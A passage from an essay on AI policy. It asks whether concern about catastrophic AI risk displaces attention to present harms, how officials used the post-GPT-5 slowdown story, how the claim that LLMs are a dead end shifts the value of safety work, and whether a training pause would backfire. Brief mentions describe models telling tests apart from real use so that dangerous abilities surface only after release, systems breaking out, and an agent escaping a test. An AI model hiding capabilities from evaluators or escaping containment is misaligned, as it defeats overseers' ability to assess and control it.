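Swoboda and colleagues drew on this work and judged the distraction argument "largely unsupported", while allowing that some distraction could occur. They point out that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This shows that a politician can attend to present harms while rejecting a bill on catastrophe, but not that he could have addressed both equally well. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so critics have reason to check the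 evidence.

Tracking the same foundations over time would give better evidence of whether funding for work on catastrophe displaces funding for present harms. If foundations that started funding work on catastrophe then cut their grants on present harms more than similar foundations did, that would show displacement. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. This shows that work on catastrophe has rich backers, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to victims of biased software.

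In lawmaking, researchers could look for bills on present harms that stalled because a committee or agency had moved its time and staff to catastrophic risk. They could also use the sudden wave of concern in September 2026 as a natural test. The critics would have a much stronger case if hearings, bills and enforcement cases on AI's present harms fell over the following year while those on a comparable subject, such as data privacy, held steady.

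### What officials did with the slowdown story

American officials have argued that AI is less dangerous than people feared because progress has not taken off. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X on August 9, 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", two days after OpenAI released GPT-5 to widespread disappointment (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). His colleague Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong".

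In the full post, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), Sacks praised the strong progress of LLMs and allowed that the situation could change. He argued that the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another, which should not happen if one model was improving itself and leaving the rest behind.

This is reasonable evidence that no single company had pulled far ahead by August 2025, but weak evidence of how capable the companies' models might become. Five companies can approach a dangerous level together, and close competition gives each a reason to hurry. Runaway progress could also start later, once AI is good enough at research.

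Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would adopt the story of a slowdown and that preparing for transformative AI would seem less urgent. Sacks held to his position, and Fortune (2026) reported in January that he equated arguing for better safety infrastructure with giving up the race for AI dominance. The steep gains of the following months show that basing policy on one disappointing release is risky.

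Sacks did not turn to present harms either. In the same post, he said predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI. He most feared an alliance of government and companies using AI for censorship, and he wanted more competition and more open models. Marcus, who shares his doubts about imminent AGI, wants much more regulation. People who stop focusing on catastrophe don't automatically turn to the victims of today's AI, and a government that wants fewer rules can use the same argument against both kinds of worry.

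The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin, describes three plausible outcomes for AI progress by 2030. It could slow or plateau because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. The Australian government's summary gives the same range. The United States commented on earlier drafts of the report but declined to sign the final version.

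The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. A plateau would ease this dilemma by allowing more time to collect evidence, but a government can't use that time until it knows the plateau is real and will last.

### What a reprieve changes

If LLMs are a dead end, some safety work loses value and some gains it. The table compares an emergency measure with a slow project. The emergency measure, such as a crash program to secure laboratories against a superhuman LLM, helps only if AGI arrives within three years. The slow project, such as founding a research field, takes ten years and helps only if AGI arrives after that. The table uses the middle values from the earlier illustrations. If LLMs lead to AGI, the chance of it arriving is 20% within three years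 and 50% within ten. If AGI needs a successor to LLMs, the chances are 3% and 25%. The table also assumes that AGI arrives eventually.

| Kind of work | Chance that it arrives in time to be useful, with LLMs in the running | The same, if LLMs are a dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency measure, useful only within three years | 22% | 3% |
| Slow project, useful only after ten years | 37.5% | 75% |

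The emergency measure loses 87% of its value, and the slow project doubles in value. The dead-end claim is therefore a good reason to move effort from urgent to slower safety work, but a much weaker reason to abandon safety work, unless the emergency measures were the only ones worth funding.

Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) sets out the general reasoning. Its main reason to wait is "nearsightedness". The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so early work may address the wrong problem or duplicate what others would have done anyway. Ord thought research done then on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as research done later.

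Other work is better done early. Changing direction helps more the sooner it happens, and skills or influence gained early remain useful for longer. Recruiting people early increases the effort available later, and Ord guessed that one early hour of building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work. Some research also needs an early start because it has many stages that must be done in order, though he was least sure how much of a head start this required.

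He therefore recommended spending a decade setting direction and building capacity, then doing more research on specific risks. That decade ended in 2024. His advice also assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, but his median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is now 2038. A critic can't simply quote the 2014 essay as a reason to wait, because under its schedule there should be more direct research by now.

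The reasoning still applies to research on a successor whose design nobody knows. A method for reading an LLM's written chain of thought, for example, would be little use if the successor didn't produce one.

In his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord also worked out how much the risk of being too late should reduce the value of a slow project. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time. One reason to hurry anyway is that few people work on AI safety now, so each can probably contribute more than they could in a more crowded field later.

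### Would a pause backfire?

In response to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, Byrnes argued that if LLMs are a dead end, pausing large training runs could bring dangerous AI closer. He thought a pause was probably good if transformative AI would be an LLM, perhaps good if it would be a similar design, and probably counterproductive if it would be something less similar.

In the last case, he reasoned, what's missing is a better algorithm, not a bigger model. Researchers divide their effort between scaling and algorithms, so those who couldn't scale would work more on algorithms. He wanted AI researchers to stop publishing ideas that could lead to transformative AI, and their managers to stop basing pay and promotion on publications. He pointed out that SpaceX, like most private companies, publishes much less than AI companies. He expected these changes to gain a little time at most.

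One reader replied that better LLMs speed up coding, writing and research, including the search for new algorithms, so pausing them could be neutral or even helpful. Byrnes, who saw LLM assistants as ordinary software tools, answered that on balance a pause would probably speed up that search, though he didn't have "great confidence" in this. The reader's point is stronger now that LLMs do much of a researcher's work, although people could still use existing models during a pause on training.

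When another reader observed that many researchers were already looking for new algorithms, Byrnes replied that insights don't appear as soon as people look for them. His example was belief propagation, a method for reasoning with probabilities. Judea Pearl published it in 1982, and Byrnes saw no obvious reason why someone couldn't have done so in 1962. If discovery depends so little on effort, moving people from scaling to algorithms would speed up discovery less than he feared.

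The length of the pause matters too. If a six-month pause doubled the effort on new algorithms and everyone then went back to LLMs, researchers would do a year's work on algorithms in six months, so the successor to LLMs would arrive about six months early. A permanent ban on large training runs could bring it years earlier, but would also limit the hardware available for scaling it up.

Readers also discussed the political risk that the public might ignore the next warning if governments halted training and nothing dangerous appeared. One reader suggested reducing this risk by stating in advance what a pause was for and what would count as success, such as a certain amount of safety research.

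Someone who accepts the dead-end claim thus has a reason to oppose a pause on large training runs, even if they think AGI would be dangerous. But the same reasoning supports closer attention to research on alternatives to LLMs, because limits on the size of training runs would mostly miss that research.

### Measures that serve both concerns

Some measures would be worth having whether AGI arrives in five years or fifty. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse, which is a general reason to expect that reducing present harms would also reduce those risks. Müller and Spielkamp describe one way present harms could worsen them, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, and weakened democracies then fail to cooperate against a larger threat.

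| Measure | What it does about present harms | What it does about a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Better computer security | Protects hospitals, banks and companies from hackers | Makes it harder to steal the system, or for the system to break out |
| Incident reporting | Shows which failures keep happening | Gives early warning of dangerous behavior |
| Liability | Compensates victims and discourages reckless tests | Makes carelessness expensive whatever the design |
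| Human checks on military uses | Catches invented intelligence and bad targets | Keeps weapons out of an AI's control |

Security is the clearest case. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. During the October hacks, Anthropic's Jason Clinton told security leaders to ask their boards for help right away, "not for ai, for the basics", in a post that Marcus reproduces. Basic measures such as installing updates quickly and limiting access also help against attackers that aren't LLMs.

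Incident reporting matters more as tests become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability might not appear until after release. If the military had to report cases like the Chinese ship to an independent body, other agencies could learn from them without relying on a leak to CNN. Most such practices were voluntary in early 2026, though a few governments had begun to require some of them.

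Liability works less well for the largest harms. A company that could pay for a billion dollars of damage would go bankrupt before paying for a trillion, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Lawmakers could partly fix this by requiring insurance, or by penalizing near misses such as an AI agent escaping from a test.

Some work addresses mainly present harms or mainly catastrophic risk. Compensating artists does almost nothing to reduce the risk from a successor to today's models, and research on aligning superintelligence does little for someone whose face appears in fake pornography. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased or abusive material from training data, which may reduce present harms but have no effect on existential risk. Funders have to choose between such projects, and the choice depends on how large they think each danger is and how much their money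 would reduce it.

A coalition for AI laws may be easier to build than the quarrel over catastrophe and present harms suggests. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* leaves open in its subtitle whether AI will cause extinction and asks why private companies should have so much power over the future. Newport, who considers superintelligence a fairy tale, also wants the government to step in. Both can support the same safety rules as people who fear extinction, even if they disagree about whether LLMs will ever become AGI.
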